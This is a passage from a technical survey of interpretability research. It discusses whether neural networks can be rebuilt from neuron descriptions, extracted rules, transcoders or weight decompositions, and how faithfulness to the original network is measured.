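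The developers also have to choose the size of the components. People can describe a tiny component exactly, such as one that checks whether two inputs are both active, but they learn little about the whole network from thousands of such descriptions. They learn more from a description of a large component, but may be unable to do the job it describes. Some components may also use concepts that people don't have, in which case someone could copy a component's arithmetic without knowing what it represents.

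As a compromise, the developers could leave unchanged any components they can't describe. They could also add a small unexplained network beside the described parts and penalize the new model for relying on it. Each exception makes it easier to keep the original accuracy, but also makes that accuracy weaker evidence that anyone understands the network.

In a simple proposed first experiment, a person looks at a photograph and writes down how strongly curves are present at each location, and these numbers replace the output of a curve detector. After about 100 images, the experimenters measure how much accuracy drops. They then repeat the test with CLIP in place of the person.

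### Replacing one neuron

The ablation scores that Oikarinen and Weng published in 2024 come close to the CLIP version of this experiment. They replaced neurons in the last block of ResNet-50, one at a time, with predictions from the neurons' descriptions. The prediction s(x) for a photograph x comes from SigLIP, as in their correlation test. The next layer needs a number of the right size, so the prediction becomes

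c · s(x) + d

where gradient descent chooses c and d to give the best score on a separate set of photographs. The network then runs with this number in place of the neuron's activation. The ablation score is

α = 1 − Σ |L_sim(x) − L(x)| / Σ |L_mean(x) − L(x)|

Here L(x) is the original network's loss on photograph x, L_sim(x) is the loss with the predicted activation, and L_mean(x) is the loss with the neuron fixed at its average. An invented example with three photographs shows how it works:

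| Photograph | Original loss | Loss with average activation | Loss with predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in the snow | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Skier | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Beach | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Sum of differences from the original | | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The score is 1 − 0.30/0.40 = 0.25. For the skier, the network does better with the average activation than with the real one, but this still counts as an error because the score measures agreement with the original network, even where that network is wrong.

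These were the average scores over all neurons in the block. The last column is an estimate based on the correlations between predicted and real activations:

| Method | Ablation score | Estimate from the correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| Network Dissection | 0.017 | 0.008 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Linear Explanations (labels) | 0.043 | 0.044 |
| Linear Explanations (SigLIP) | 0.073 | 0.074 |

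Even with the best descriptions, the network's losses changed about 93 per cent as much as they did with the neuron stuck at its average. Oikarinen and Weng found that the ablation score rises roughly with the square of the correlation r, and a short calculation suggests why. The best-scaled predictions have errors √(1 − r²) times as large as those from always guessing the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the error in the activation, then

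α ≈ 1 − √(1 − r²)

which is about r²/2 when r is small. The estimate matches both versions of Linear Explanations almost exactly. It is too low for the older methods, perhaps because a few well-described neurons raise their average scores.

By the same formula, a score of 0.5 would require a correlation of 0.87, and a score of 0.9 would require 0.995. Some individual neurons may already be replaceable with a score of 0.5. Oikarinen and Weng found a few neurons in a vision transformer whose descriptions reached correlations above 0.9, although they saw none in convolutional networks.

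They give three possible reasons for the low averages: the neurons may have no simple description, the descriptions may be poor, or SigLIP may be poor at applying them. They suspect that the neurons account for much of the problem. The predicting model also matters. When they replaced SigLIP with a weaker model from the CLIP family, the correlation for their best descriptions fell from 0.38 to 0.30. Newer image-text models might therefore raise the 2024 scores with the same descriptions.

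The last block is also a favourable place to test, because ResNet-50 averages each of its activation maps before classifying the image, so the final step uses only one number per map. Replacing a filter in an earlier layer requires predicting its whole map, which this method doesn't do. In the first three blocks, even its predictions of the map's average have a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.27 with the actual values. Oikarinen and Weng suggest predicting activations at each location with a program that outlines objects, which would take more computation.

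### Errors across several layers

A fully rebuilt network would pass the errors of each layer on to the next. Suppose that each rebuilt layer's output has a correlation of 0.38 with what the original layer would give for the same input, and that every layer's errors are independent of the others. The correlations then multiply, so two layers keep 0.38 × 0.38, or about 0.14:

| Correlation per layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers | After 10 layers |
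|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 | below 0.001 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

At 0.38 per layer, the third layer's activations would account for only 0.3 per cent of the variation in the original activations. Even 0.90 per layer, far better than current descriptions achieve for most neurons, would not be enough for a deep network.

Real networks could do better than this because many neurons carry similar information. Suppose a later neuron adds up 100 dog neurons, each with an activation of 1 and a typical error of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the sum is 100 with a typical error of 10. Biases can also remove small errors. For example, a false activation of 0.2 has no effect on a neuron with a bias of −0.5, a weight of 1 and no other input. In a ResNet, information can also bypass a badly rebuilt block. The final answer is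 correct as long as the right class still gets the highest score.

Rebuilt networks could also do worse, because the errors in their neurons are unlikely to be independent. If SigLIP predicts all 100 dog neurons and mistakes a wolf for a dog, all 100 predictions are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out. A rebuilt layer may also produce combinations of activations that the later layers never received in training. With superposition, an error in one neuron can also turn the pattern for one feature into the pattern for another.

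One way to stop errors from building up is to predict every neuron directly from the photograph, as Oikarinen and Weng do. But if someone replaced several complete layers this way in an ordinary chain of layers, only the last replaced layer would affect the output, so the output would not test the descriptions of the earlier ones. In the forum proposal, later components take the answers of earlier ones as input, so every description affects the output, but errors can accumulate.

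Successfully replacing a whole layer is also meaningless if the layer does nothing. In one large vision transformer, Oikarinen and Weng found that no neuron in the last block responded to any image. They could delete the block without changing the network's accuracy.

### Rules in place of the last layers

Systems that extract logical rules do replace several working layers at once. Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi (2020), in *ERIC*, applied this to VGG16, a convolutional network with 13 convolutional layers and three further layers that turn their output into class scores. Their program, ERIC, works as follows:

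1. It measures the total activation of each neuron in a chosen layer for every training photograph.
2. It counts a neuron as "on" if this total is above the neuron's average, and as "off" otherwise.
3. It builds decision trees that predict the network's answer from which neurons are on or off, and turns the branches into rules.
4. A person names the neurons in the rules by looking at the ten photographs that activate each one most.

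The networks had to distinguish three kinds of road scene. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, ERIC produced 25 rules, including "if there is a crowd and no grass, it is a street". The rules were 89.4 per cent accurate on validation images, compared with 94.8 per cent for the network. Over ten combinations of scenes, accuracy fell by an average of about 10 percentage points when the rules replaced the network, though the drop ranged from almost nothing to 21 points.

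Townsend and colleagues also show three photographs that the rules and the network misclassified in the same way. In one, trees hid the houses along a street, and both classified the scene as a forest road. Shared mistakes are better evidence that the rules match the network than shared correct answers, because any good classifier gives correct answers, but three examples are not many.

ERIC can also chain rules together, so that the neurons in one layer determine those in the next, which directly tests how errors accumulate. As Townsend and colleagues extended the chain from layer 13 back to layer 8, accuracy fell and the number of conditions grew exponentially. They still call the accuracies reasonable, so the decline was milder than we would expect from the table for 0.38. But ERIC fits its rules to the network's recorded activations, which is much easier than working from descriptions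 in words.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, replaced everything after VGG16's last convolutional layer with rules that can have exceptions, such as "birds fly, unless they are penguins". Besides accuracy, they measured fidelity, the share of test images for which the rules and the original network give the same answer. The ERIC figures here come from its developers' own papers, which used a similar setup:

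| Task | Network accuracy | ERIC accuracy | ERIC fidelity | NeSyFOLD accuracy | NeSyFOLD fidelity | Conditions in NeSyFOLD's rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% | 89% | 92% | 93% | 28 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 81% | 82% | 84% | 85% | 49 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 63% | 65% | 64% | 67% | 131 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 36% | 39% | 42% | 46% | 131 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 418 |

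With ten kinds of room, the rules agree with the network on fewer than half of the images, even though they still use all 13 of the original convolutional layers. Padalkar and colleagues attribute the loss to reducing more and more neurons to on or off as the number of classes grows. The rules also become harder to read. They contain 418 conditions, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that people's ability to understand such a model drops dramatically as the number of conditions increases.

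NeSyFOLD names its neurons automatically, much as Network Dissection does. A finished rule might be "if there is a bathtub and no bed, it is a bathroom". But when the rule runs, "bathtub" only means that neuron 52 is on, and changing the label to "giraffe" would not affect the program's accuracy. These systems therefore test whether a few on-off neurons can replace the last layers, not whether the descriptions of those neurons are right. In the forum proposal, a wrong description changes what the new network does.

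To test the label, someone would have to set "bathtub" to true or false by looking for a bathtub in the photograph. Padalkar and colleagues ran a weaker check. For correctly classified images, they looked at the region that activated the neuron and counted the label as right if at least one of its concepts was visible there. Labels with more concepts pass this check more easily, and the success rate did rise as they allowed more concepts per label.

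Later versions changed the network to suit the rules. *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) retrained VGG16 with an extra objective that assigns a few neurons to each class. It pushes these neurons towards 1 for images of that class and the others towards 0, so rounding them loses little information. Averaged over seven tasks, the rules reached 87 per cent accuracy, against 90 per cent for the retrained network and 78 per cent for the best earlier version of NeSyFOLD. Fidelity also averaged 87 per cent, but was still only 63 per cent on ten kinds of room.

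The best results came from assigning neurons to classes at random, regardless of what they already responded to. This doesn't reveal what the neurons in an existing classifier compute, though it may be a good way to build a readable one.

In another version, Padalkar and colleagues left out the usual training objective, so the network's output layers never learned to classify. The rules classified 79 per cent of images correctly but agreed with the network on only 24 per cent. This case is extreme, but it shows that rules can be accurate without describing the network.

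A version for vision transformers raises the same problem. Padalkar and Gupta (2025), in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, replaced the output layer with 128 new neurons and trained the modified network to make them nearly binary. The rules averaged 98 per cent accuracy, compared with 93 per cent for an ordinary transformer. They report no fidelity, so the rules may be a better classifier without being a faithful account of the original. For three kinds of room, the program tries the rules in this order:

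1. If the "bed" neuron is on, it is a bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if the "water cooler, tray, refrigerator, range" neuron is off, it is a bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if the "refrigerator" neuron is on, it is a kitchen.

These rules are 99 per cent accurate, but Padalkar and Gupta found that only the "bed" neuron clearly responds to what its label names, while the other two respond to mixtures of things. In the list for ten kinds of room, the only condition in the rule for a home office is that a neuron labelled "bed" is on. Rules for this task averaged 94 per cent accuracy, so rules can be accurate even when their labels are misleading.

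### Training a network to use named concepts

Concept bottleneck models avoid the need to find out what a neuron means by fixing its meaning in advance. The developers choose a list of concepts and label the training images with them. One part of the network learns to predict the concepts, and another part predicts the class from those predictions alone. For a bird classifier, the last step might be

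cardinal = 2 · red wings + 1 · thick beak − 3 · webbed feet

If the network wrongly reports webbed feet, a person can set that value to zero and see how the answer changes.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) compares these models with neuro-symbolic ones, which include networks with built-in logical rules. The last step of a concept bottleneck model is simple enough for a person to work through, which isn't always true of a reasoning layer. The paper also warns that neuro-symbolic models trained only on the final labels can be accurate while their "concepts" encode unrelated things. For example, if a built-in rule classifies anything with wings and a beak as a bird, the network could learn to detect beaks with its "wings" neuron and wings with its "beak" neuron without changing the rule's answers. Labelling the concepts during training makes such swaps less likely.

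A concept bottleneck model can be easier to follow than a rebuilt network, but it doesn't explain an existing network. It also contains only the concepts its developers thought of. Townsend and colleagues point out that networks designed to be explainable search a narrower range of solutions, which may make it harder to learn anything new from them. One neuron in their VGG16 responded to forest scenes, often with something in the centre, such as a car, a lake or planks of wood. They couldn't find a good word for this, so they called it "TreesMisc". Nobody would have listed this concept in advance, but the neuron was useful enough to appear in ERIC's rules.

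Researchers have also tried to express an existing network's activations in named concepts without retraining it. *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) did this for the image patches in a vision transformer. The reconstruction's accuracy score was 0.98, almost perfect by the paper's measure. But the score for deleting concepts, which is meant to show whether the prediction depends on them, was only 0.02, and the concepts did not correspond to clear parts of the image.

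The paper calls this a negative result. The transformer predicts from a separate summary of the image rather than directly from the patches, so changing the patches may be the wrong test. The paper recommends looking for concepts in the attention steps that feed this summary, and measuring deletion there.

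## Replacement networks built from learned features

The descriptions in the previous section were too inaccurate to stand in for whole layers. Another approach is to train small networks to imitate parts of the original, allowing only a few features in them to be active at a time, and to name those features after training. The resulting replacement network can match the original far more closely than one built from descriptions. But training sets all its parameters, and the names play no part in the calculation, so a close match is not evidence that the features were named correctly.

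### Autoencoders, transcoders and error terms

A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers for each image patch, and often another for a "class token" that collects information about the whole image. Each attention step, and each small network between attention steps, adds its output to these lists. Researchers call the running totals the residual stream.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the residual stream at one layer as a few active features. This shows what the network represents at that layer, but not how it gets from there to the next. A transcoder imitates one of the small networks instead, taking the same input x and predicting the output. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as

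TC(x) = W_dec φ( W_enc x + b_enc ) + b_dec ≈ MLP(x)

where MLP is the original small network, W_enc turns the input into a score for each feature, φ sets most of these scores to zero, and W_dec turns the remaining ones into an output. Each feature therefore has a direction that it reads from the input and another that it writes to the output.

Suppose a patch has the input (1, 0.2), and a transcoder feature reads the first number and writes (0, 2). Its activity is 1, so the transcoder outputs (0, 2). If the original network outputs (0.1, 1.9), the transcoder has missed (0.1, −0.1). Researchers call this remainder the error term. *What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, gives the general formula

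a = Σ x_i d_i + ε

where a is the original activation, x_i is the activity of feature i, d_i is its direction and ε is the error term. Adding ε back makes the replacement match the original perfectly on that image, however poor the features are. A claim that a replacement network behaves like the original therefore means little without knowing how much of the work its error terms do.

### Replacing the small networks in CLIP

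Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, tried the replacement without error terms on two versions of CLIP's image network. They used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer as well as their own. The predicted output of layer j is

ŷ_j = Σ z_i W(i → j), summed over all layers i ≤ j

where z_i holds the active features of layer i and W(i → j) holds the directions they write to layer j. In two of the three variants, at most 128 features were active per patch.

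On average, the transcoders reproduced between 85 and 95 per cent of the variation in the original outputs, depending on the network, the images and the variant. In the network with larger patches, the best variant reproduced almost all of the variation in the first and last layers, but only about 86 per cent in layers 7 to 9. That 86 per cent corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.93, compared with 0.38 for the best descriptions of neurons in ResNet-50. The networks and measures differ, but the gap is large enough to show that fitting a replacement is much easier than building one from verbal descriptions.

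These scores come from running each transcoder on the original network's activations. When transcoders replace several small networks in a row, each one after the first gets input that the earlier ones have distorted. Chatzoudis and colleagues found that CLIP kept its accuracy best when they replaced only the later layers, or all layers but only for the class token. In some cases accuracy improved, which is a flaw in a replica because the new network must have classified some images differently from the original.

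Because the formula for ŷ_j is a sum, it also shows which layers contribute to the final result. For image patches, most of each layer's output came from features of the same layer, while many earlier layers contributed to the class token. Keeping only the four most important of the twelve layers' contributions to the final representation recovered the original accuracy. This narrows the search, but each of those layers still has thousands of features.

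### The residual replacement model

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, whose curve circuit and feature ratings appeared in earlier sections, uses autoencoders instead of transcoders. The team trained an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, then drew a diagram with a node for each feature and for each layer's error term, and connections only between neighbouring layers. To keep the diagram readable, they averaged each feature over all patches and gave the attention steps and small networks no nodes of their own, so these appear only through their effect on the connections.

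For each image, the program selects a circuit by working backwards:

1. In the last layer, it picks the k features that contribute most to the score for the target class, measured relative to the average score of all classes.
2. In the layer before, it estimates how much each feature contributes through the features already chosen, and again picks the top k.
3. It repeats step 2 until it reaches the first layer.

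Earlier methods for language models counted a feature's influence through all later features, while the new method counts only its influence through the chosen ones. Suppose feature A contributes 1 to the class score through the chosen features and 3 through others, while feature B contributes 2, all through the chosen ones. The earlier methods would pick A, but the new one picks B. Picking B makes the circuit more connected.

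The circuit for a photograph of a Granny Smith apple is easy to follow with three features per layer. Features for green dominate up to layer 5. A feature for round shapes appears in layer 6 and becomes a feature for round fruit by layer 8, and layer 9 has a feature specific to Granny Smiths.

The team scored its circuits on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The main measure, faithfulness, is

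( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(G) − m(∅) )

where m(G) is the class score with everything in place, m(C) is the score when only the circuit keeps its activations, and m(∅) is the score when nothing does. Everything outside the circuit takes its median value over the dataset. If the full score is 10, the score with nothing in place is 2 and the circuit gives 9, the faithfulness is 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

| Circuit | Transformer trained on labelled images | DINOv2 | CLIP |
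|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Neurons, earlier method | 23.0% | 25.8% | 29.2% |
| Neurons, new selection and corrected gradients | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random features | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Features, earlier method | 64.9% | 58.9% | 50.7% |
| Features, new selection | 74.2% | 64.1% | 52.2% |
| Features, new selection and corrected gradients | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

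Features did better than neurons with every method, but the scores also depend on how well the program finds the important units. With the earlier method, neurons in the first transformer did no better than random ones, and correcting the noisy gradients was the main reason they reached 61.4 per cent. A better way of choosing neurons might raise their scores further. The comparison also seems to use individual numbers in the residual stream as its "neurons", since those are what the autoencoders rewrite. Neurons inside the small networks, which have a nonlinear step of their own, might give different results.

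The second measure, completeness, is how much of the score remains when the program removes the circuit and keeps everything else. Removing the best feature circuits lowered the score by 99.6 to 99.8 per cent, but removing random feature circuits lowered it by 78 to 90 per cent, so this measure hardly distinguishes a good circuit from an arbitrary one.

Causality, the third measure, tests the connections between a circuit's features. The program removes the circuit's features in one layer and records how far the activations of its features in later layers fall. The average drop was about 54 per cent in all three transformers, compared with 31 to 36 per cent for random circuits. The connections are therefore real, but on average the later features kept nearly half their activation from other sources. A circuit can evidently preserve the class score despite this. An earlier algorithm for finding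 circuits, which the team reimplemented, matched or slightly exceeded these causality scores, although its faithfulness was only 37 to 56 per cent.

### What the 94 per cent includes

The faithfulness scores are for circuits that can include error terms as well as named features, and the paper reports no score without the error terms. An error term is a single node in the diagram, but it can carry anything the autoencoder missed, and the team accepted autoencoders that left up to 15 per cent of the activations unexplained. The team's analysis suggests that error terms matter in building the features of layers 1 and 9, and one appears in the circuit for a feature that detects the left side of objects.

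A replacement network made only of features would lose some of the variation in the activations at every layer in turn. This might not lower its scores much, given how well DINOv3's classifications withstood degraded activations in the test by Fel and colleagues, but that test did not cover such repeated losses.

Averaging over patches makes the diagrams look simpler than the circuits being tested. The team describes removing whole features, not their activations in single patches, so a selected feature presumably keeps a separate value in each of the roughly 200 patches. If so, the circuit can use the locations of the green and the round shape, while the diagram shows only that they are somewhere in the image. The original attention steps and small networks also still run between the layers. So the 94.1 per cent shows that the transformer can manage with the selected features, but not that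 anyone could calculate its answer from the diagram.

The size of the circuits is another reason for caution. Each figure in the table is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size, which ranges from none of a layer's features to all of them. On a linear scale, circuits with more than a tenth of the features would make up 90 per cent of that area. Few features are active in any one patch, so circuits of that size may contain most of the important ones. The figures therefore don't show how faithful the readable diagrams with three features per layer are. The team also capped faithfulness at 100 per cent, so a circuit that pushes the class score well above the original network's counts as a perfect match.

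### Differences on inputs nobody tested

A replacement can agree with the original on ordinary inputs and differ on unusual ones. Suppose the original computes ReLU(x), the replacement computes x, and x lies between 0.2 and 1 for every test input. The two agree perfectly on the test inputs, but if a slightly different input gives x = −0.3, the original outputs 0 and the replacement outputs −0.3.

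Ladner and Althoff tested this in language models, using published autoencoders and transcoders for five model families. They reworded sentences in ways meant to preserve their meaning and compared the 20 most active features before and after. On a scale where 1 means the same 20 features, the overlap averaged between 0.37 and 0.79 when they replaced one word with a synonym, depending on the model and the type of replacement. When they rephrased the whole sentence, it fell to between 0.13 and 0.54. A score of 0.13 means four or five of the 20 features stayed the same.

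Changed features alone don't prove that the replacement is at fault, because the original may have changed too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the two networks. They call a transcoder δ-equivalent to the original at a given layer if

| MLP(x) − TC(x) | ≤ δ

for each output number and every x in a set that covers the possible rewordings. Nobody can test every member of such a set, so they used a program that follows the whole set through both networks at once and calculates a limit that the difference can't exceed. Searching for bad cases gives a lower bound on the worst difference, and the true value lies between the two.

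In GPT-2, the replacements became less faithful in later layers. The lower bound on their error rose along with the upper bound, so cautious calculation does not fully explain the increase. Retraining one autoencoder to keep the upper bound small reduced it by about 90 per cent. Even so, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features when the text was reworded. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21 per cent of the mildest rewordings.

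These guarantees cover one layer at a time, because the calculation is still too demanding for a whole language model. The same definition would work for images, using the set of all pictures within a small distance of a photograph, but Ladner and Althoff tested only text.

### An explanation of the substitute

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, raise the more basic objection that a diagram made from a replacement network primarily explains the replacement, and applies to the original only if the two work alike. Researchers judge this mainly by comparing outputs, but a replacement that always gave the same outputs as the original would pass even if its readable parts matched nothing in the original. They compare applying the diagram to the original with drawing conclusions about one species from a model organism, which needs a separate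 argument.

The usual reply is that researchers can test the explanation on the original model. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A diagram made with a cross-layer transcoder showed a "Texas" feature leading to the answer "Austin". When the team replaced this feature with one for California, the original model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld accept that this check is partly independent of the substitute, because a wrong diagram would tend to predict effects that don't appear. They think the check reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the features still come from the transcoder.

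The residual replacement model passed a similar test on images. Its circuit for a photograph of a freight car included a feature for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars but doesn't define them. The team removed this feature from the transformer and did the same with one misleading feature for each of six other classes. It then measured how well the class score separates pictures of the real object from pictures that contain only the misleading cue, with 1 as a perfect result. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, from 84.9 to 84.8 per cent. The transformer had evidently been using these features, whether or not its internal parts resemble those of the replacement model.

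Such tests are better at confirming that a feature matters than at finding steps the diagram has left out. In an online comment about his group's work on small artificial examples, Lange argues that cross-layer transcoders tend to miss features in the middle layers, even when their reconstruction is perfect, because they are trained to use few features. For example, a network might detect wheels in layer 1, use them to detect cars in layer 2, and use cars to detect streets in layer 3. A cross-layer transcoder could produce the outputs of layers 2 and 3 directly from its wheel feature. This takes one active feature instead of three, so training favours it.

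Removing the wheel feature from the original network would then seem to confirm the diagram, because both the car and street signals would disappear. To expose the mistake, someone would have to change only the car signal in the original network and see the street signal change with it. The diagram has no car feature, so nobody would think of this test from looking at it.

### Splitting the weights instead

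Parameter decomposition divides up the original network's weights instead of building a substitute network. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, splits a network into components that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for any one input. Its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition, uses simpler components that each read one direction and write another, much like a transcoder's features.

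A weight matrix can be split in many ways, so the method also needs to know which inputs occur. Take a layer that multiplies its two inputs by

| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Output 2 | 1 | 2 |

The matrix can be split by column, with one piece for input 1 and another for input 2, or into one piece that responds to the sum of the inputs and one that responds to their difference. Either pair adds up to the full matrix. If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), the column split needs only one piece at a time, while the other split needs both. If they are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the reverse is true. Parameter decomposition favors whichever split needs fewer pieces per input.

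*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from April 2026, adds a stricter test. If a piece is unnecessary for an input, removing it fully or partly, alone or with any other unnecessary pieces, should not harm the output. During training, the program searches for the combination of removals that damages the output most and adjusts the pieces to withstand it. This makes it harder for a piece to look unnecessary only because another one cancels its effect. An extra component holds any weights the pieces don't account for, and plays a similar role to an error term.

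The team applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The pieces reproduced the model's behaviour as accurately as transcoders with fewer active parts, and were about as easy to interpret. They also let the team describe attention operations spread over several attention heads, the parallel units in an attention step. In a small demonstration, the team edited the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions as expected. Editing a transcoder's weights would not change the model, because they are separate from the model's own weights.

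Larger models are more difficult. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried the April method on a single weight matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. They tested the results by giving another language model four texts that activate one piece of the matrix and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asking it to find the odd one out. It was right 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62 per cent for pieces found with the method that Cao and colleagues propose. Their method learns features of the activations at the same time as the pieces of the weights, and links each piece to one feature. It also compares the pieces' output directly with that of the original matrix, instead of measuring the effect on the model's final output.

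The improvement had a drawback, because Cao and colleagues left out the removal test after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. They also show that a transcoder is a special case of their method, so the two approaches are closer than "splitting the weights" suggests. A decomposition that only has to reproduce one matrix's output on typical inputs could take some of the same shortcuts as a transcoder.

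Neither 2026 paper tests a vision network. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* claims that parameter decomposition works for any architecture, and a convolutional filter is also a set of weights that reads some directions and writes others. InceptionV1's curve detectors would be a good first test, because researchers have worked out by hand what many of their weights do.

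## When a rebuilt network counts as faithful

A rebuilt network is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the original, and mechanistically faithful if its intermediate steps match too. Researchers often write "faithful" without saying which kind they mean. The faithfulness scores of the residual replacement model, for example, measure outputs. A network can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, and its builder may learn nothing from it even if it is both.

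### Same outputs, different steps

Both definitions depend on a set of inputs D. Behavioural faithfulness requires the outputs to agree closely for every input in D. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines the stricter kind, explanatory faithfulness, which requires the explanation's activations at each layer to match the network's own for inputs in D.

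How closely they have to match is up to the researcher. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turn this choice into an explicit limit ε. For every part f of the network that the explanation covers, they require

d(f, f*) ≤ ε

where f* is the part as someone would reconstruct it from its explanation, and d measures how far apart the two are. They compare parts instead of layers because a network can spread one step over several layers. D could contain only natural photographs, or also cases in which a researcher has changed activations by hand, which is more demanding.

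For a small example, take a network that should output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is on. Here are two ways to build it:

Network A: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2·h₂

Network B: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂

| a, b | A: h₁, h₂ | A: output | B: h₁, h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
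| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts how many inputs are on and cancels the count if it reaches two. Network B has one neuron for "a without b" and another for "b without a". If B is a rebuild of A, it is behaviourally faithful on these four inputs but not mechanistically faithful.

If the inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, networks A and B no longer always agree. For a = b = 0.5, network A gives 1 and network B gives 0. But some pairs of networks agree on every possible input. The boundary detector in the section on weights computed ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l), where l and r are the amounts of fine pattern on the left and right. Since l and r are never negative, ReLU leaves them unchanged, so another network could compute the same result as 2·ReLU(l − r) − l + r. This second network has no neuron for "pattern on the right only".

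Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting, where many different algorithms put a list in the same order. He adds that two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably have to be the same program. This is a reason to check a replacement at every layer, not only at the end.

### Exact copies that explain nothing

Copying the weights gives a network that is perfectly faithful in both senses. For a neuron whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1, a truth table is another kind of exact copy, though only of the neuron's behaviour. Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if

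1.15·A + 0.95·B − 1.05·C ≥ 0.52

| A | B | C | Left-hand side | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.15 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.10 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1 |

The neuron is on if at least two of "A is on", "B is on" and "C is off" are true. This sentence covers all eight rows as accurately as the table does and, unlike the table, is easy to remember and apply.

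With 8 inputs, the table has 256 rows, and a person could read them all and still miss the rule. A 3-by-3 filter over 64 channels has 576 inputs, so its table would have 2⁵⁷⁶ rows, or about 10¹⁷³, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Shi and colleagues got exact copies without writing out such tables. They worked with small convolutional networks that distinguish two handwritten digits in black and white pictures of 16 by 16 pixels:

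1. They trained each network with smooth activations and then replaced these with steps, so that every neuron outputs 0 or 1.
2. A program converted each neuron into a Boolean circuit, which consists of AND, OR and NOT gates.
3. The program connected these circuits in the same way as the neurons.
4. It converted the result into a more restricted kind of circuit, which can quickly answer questions that would otherwise require checking all 2²⁵⁶ possible pictures.

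One network told 0 from 1 with 98.74 per cent accuracy, and its final circuit had 5,900 nodes. For one picture of a 0, Shi and colleagues used the circuit to find three white pixels that guarantee the answer "0" whatever the other 253 pixels are. When they filled in the other pixels to look like a 1, the network still answered "0". They also found a block of pixels that has no effect on the answer, because only one filter depends on these pixels and its output never affects the answer.

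These are exact facts about what the network does, but they came from querying the circuit with a program. Few people could learn much by reading 5,900 nodes. The conversion can also erase how the network reached its answers. *BDD4BNN* (2021) notes that a decision diagram, which Shi and colleagues use for single neurons, can serve as a canonical form of a Boolean function. Once the order of the inputs is fixed, two networks that compute the same function have the same fully simplified diagram, so nobody could tell from the diagram whether network A or network B had been converted.

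The method is also limited to small cases. In the worst case, the size of a neuron's diagram grows as 2 to the power of half the number of inputs. Rounding the weights helps. Shi and colleagues tested a single-neuron classifier with 256 inputs. It was 98.6 per cent accurate with two-digit weights, but with five-digit weights the program ran out of memory in all ten attempts. InceptionV1 is much larger, and its activations are not limited to 0 and 1.

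### Recovering weights from outputs

It is sometimes possible to copy a network without seeing its weights. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the outputs of a ReLU network often determine its weights. The output of such a network consists of flat pieces that meet where some neuron switches on or off. These boundaries are straight for neurons in the first layer, but for later neurons they bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier ones. The boundaries' positions and the angles at which they bend contain information about the weights.

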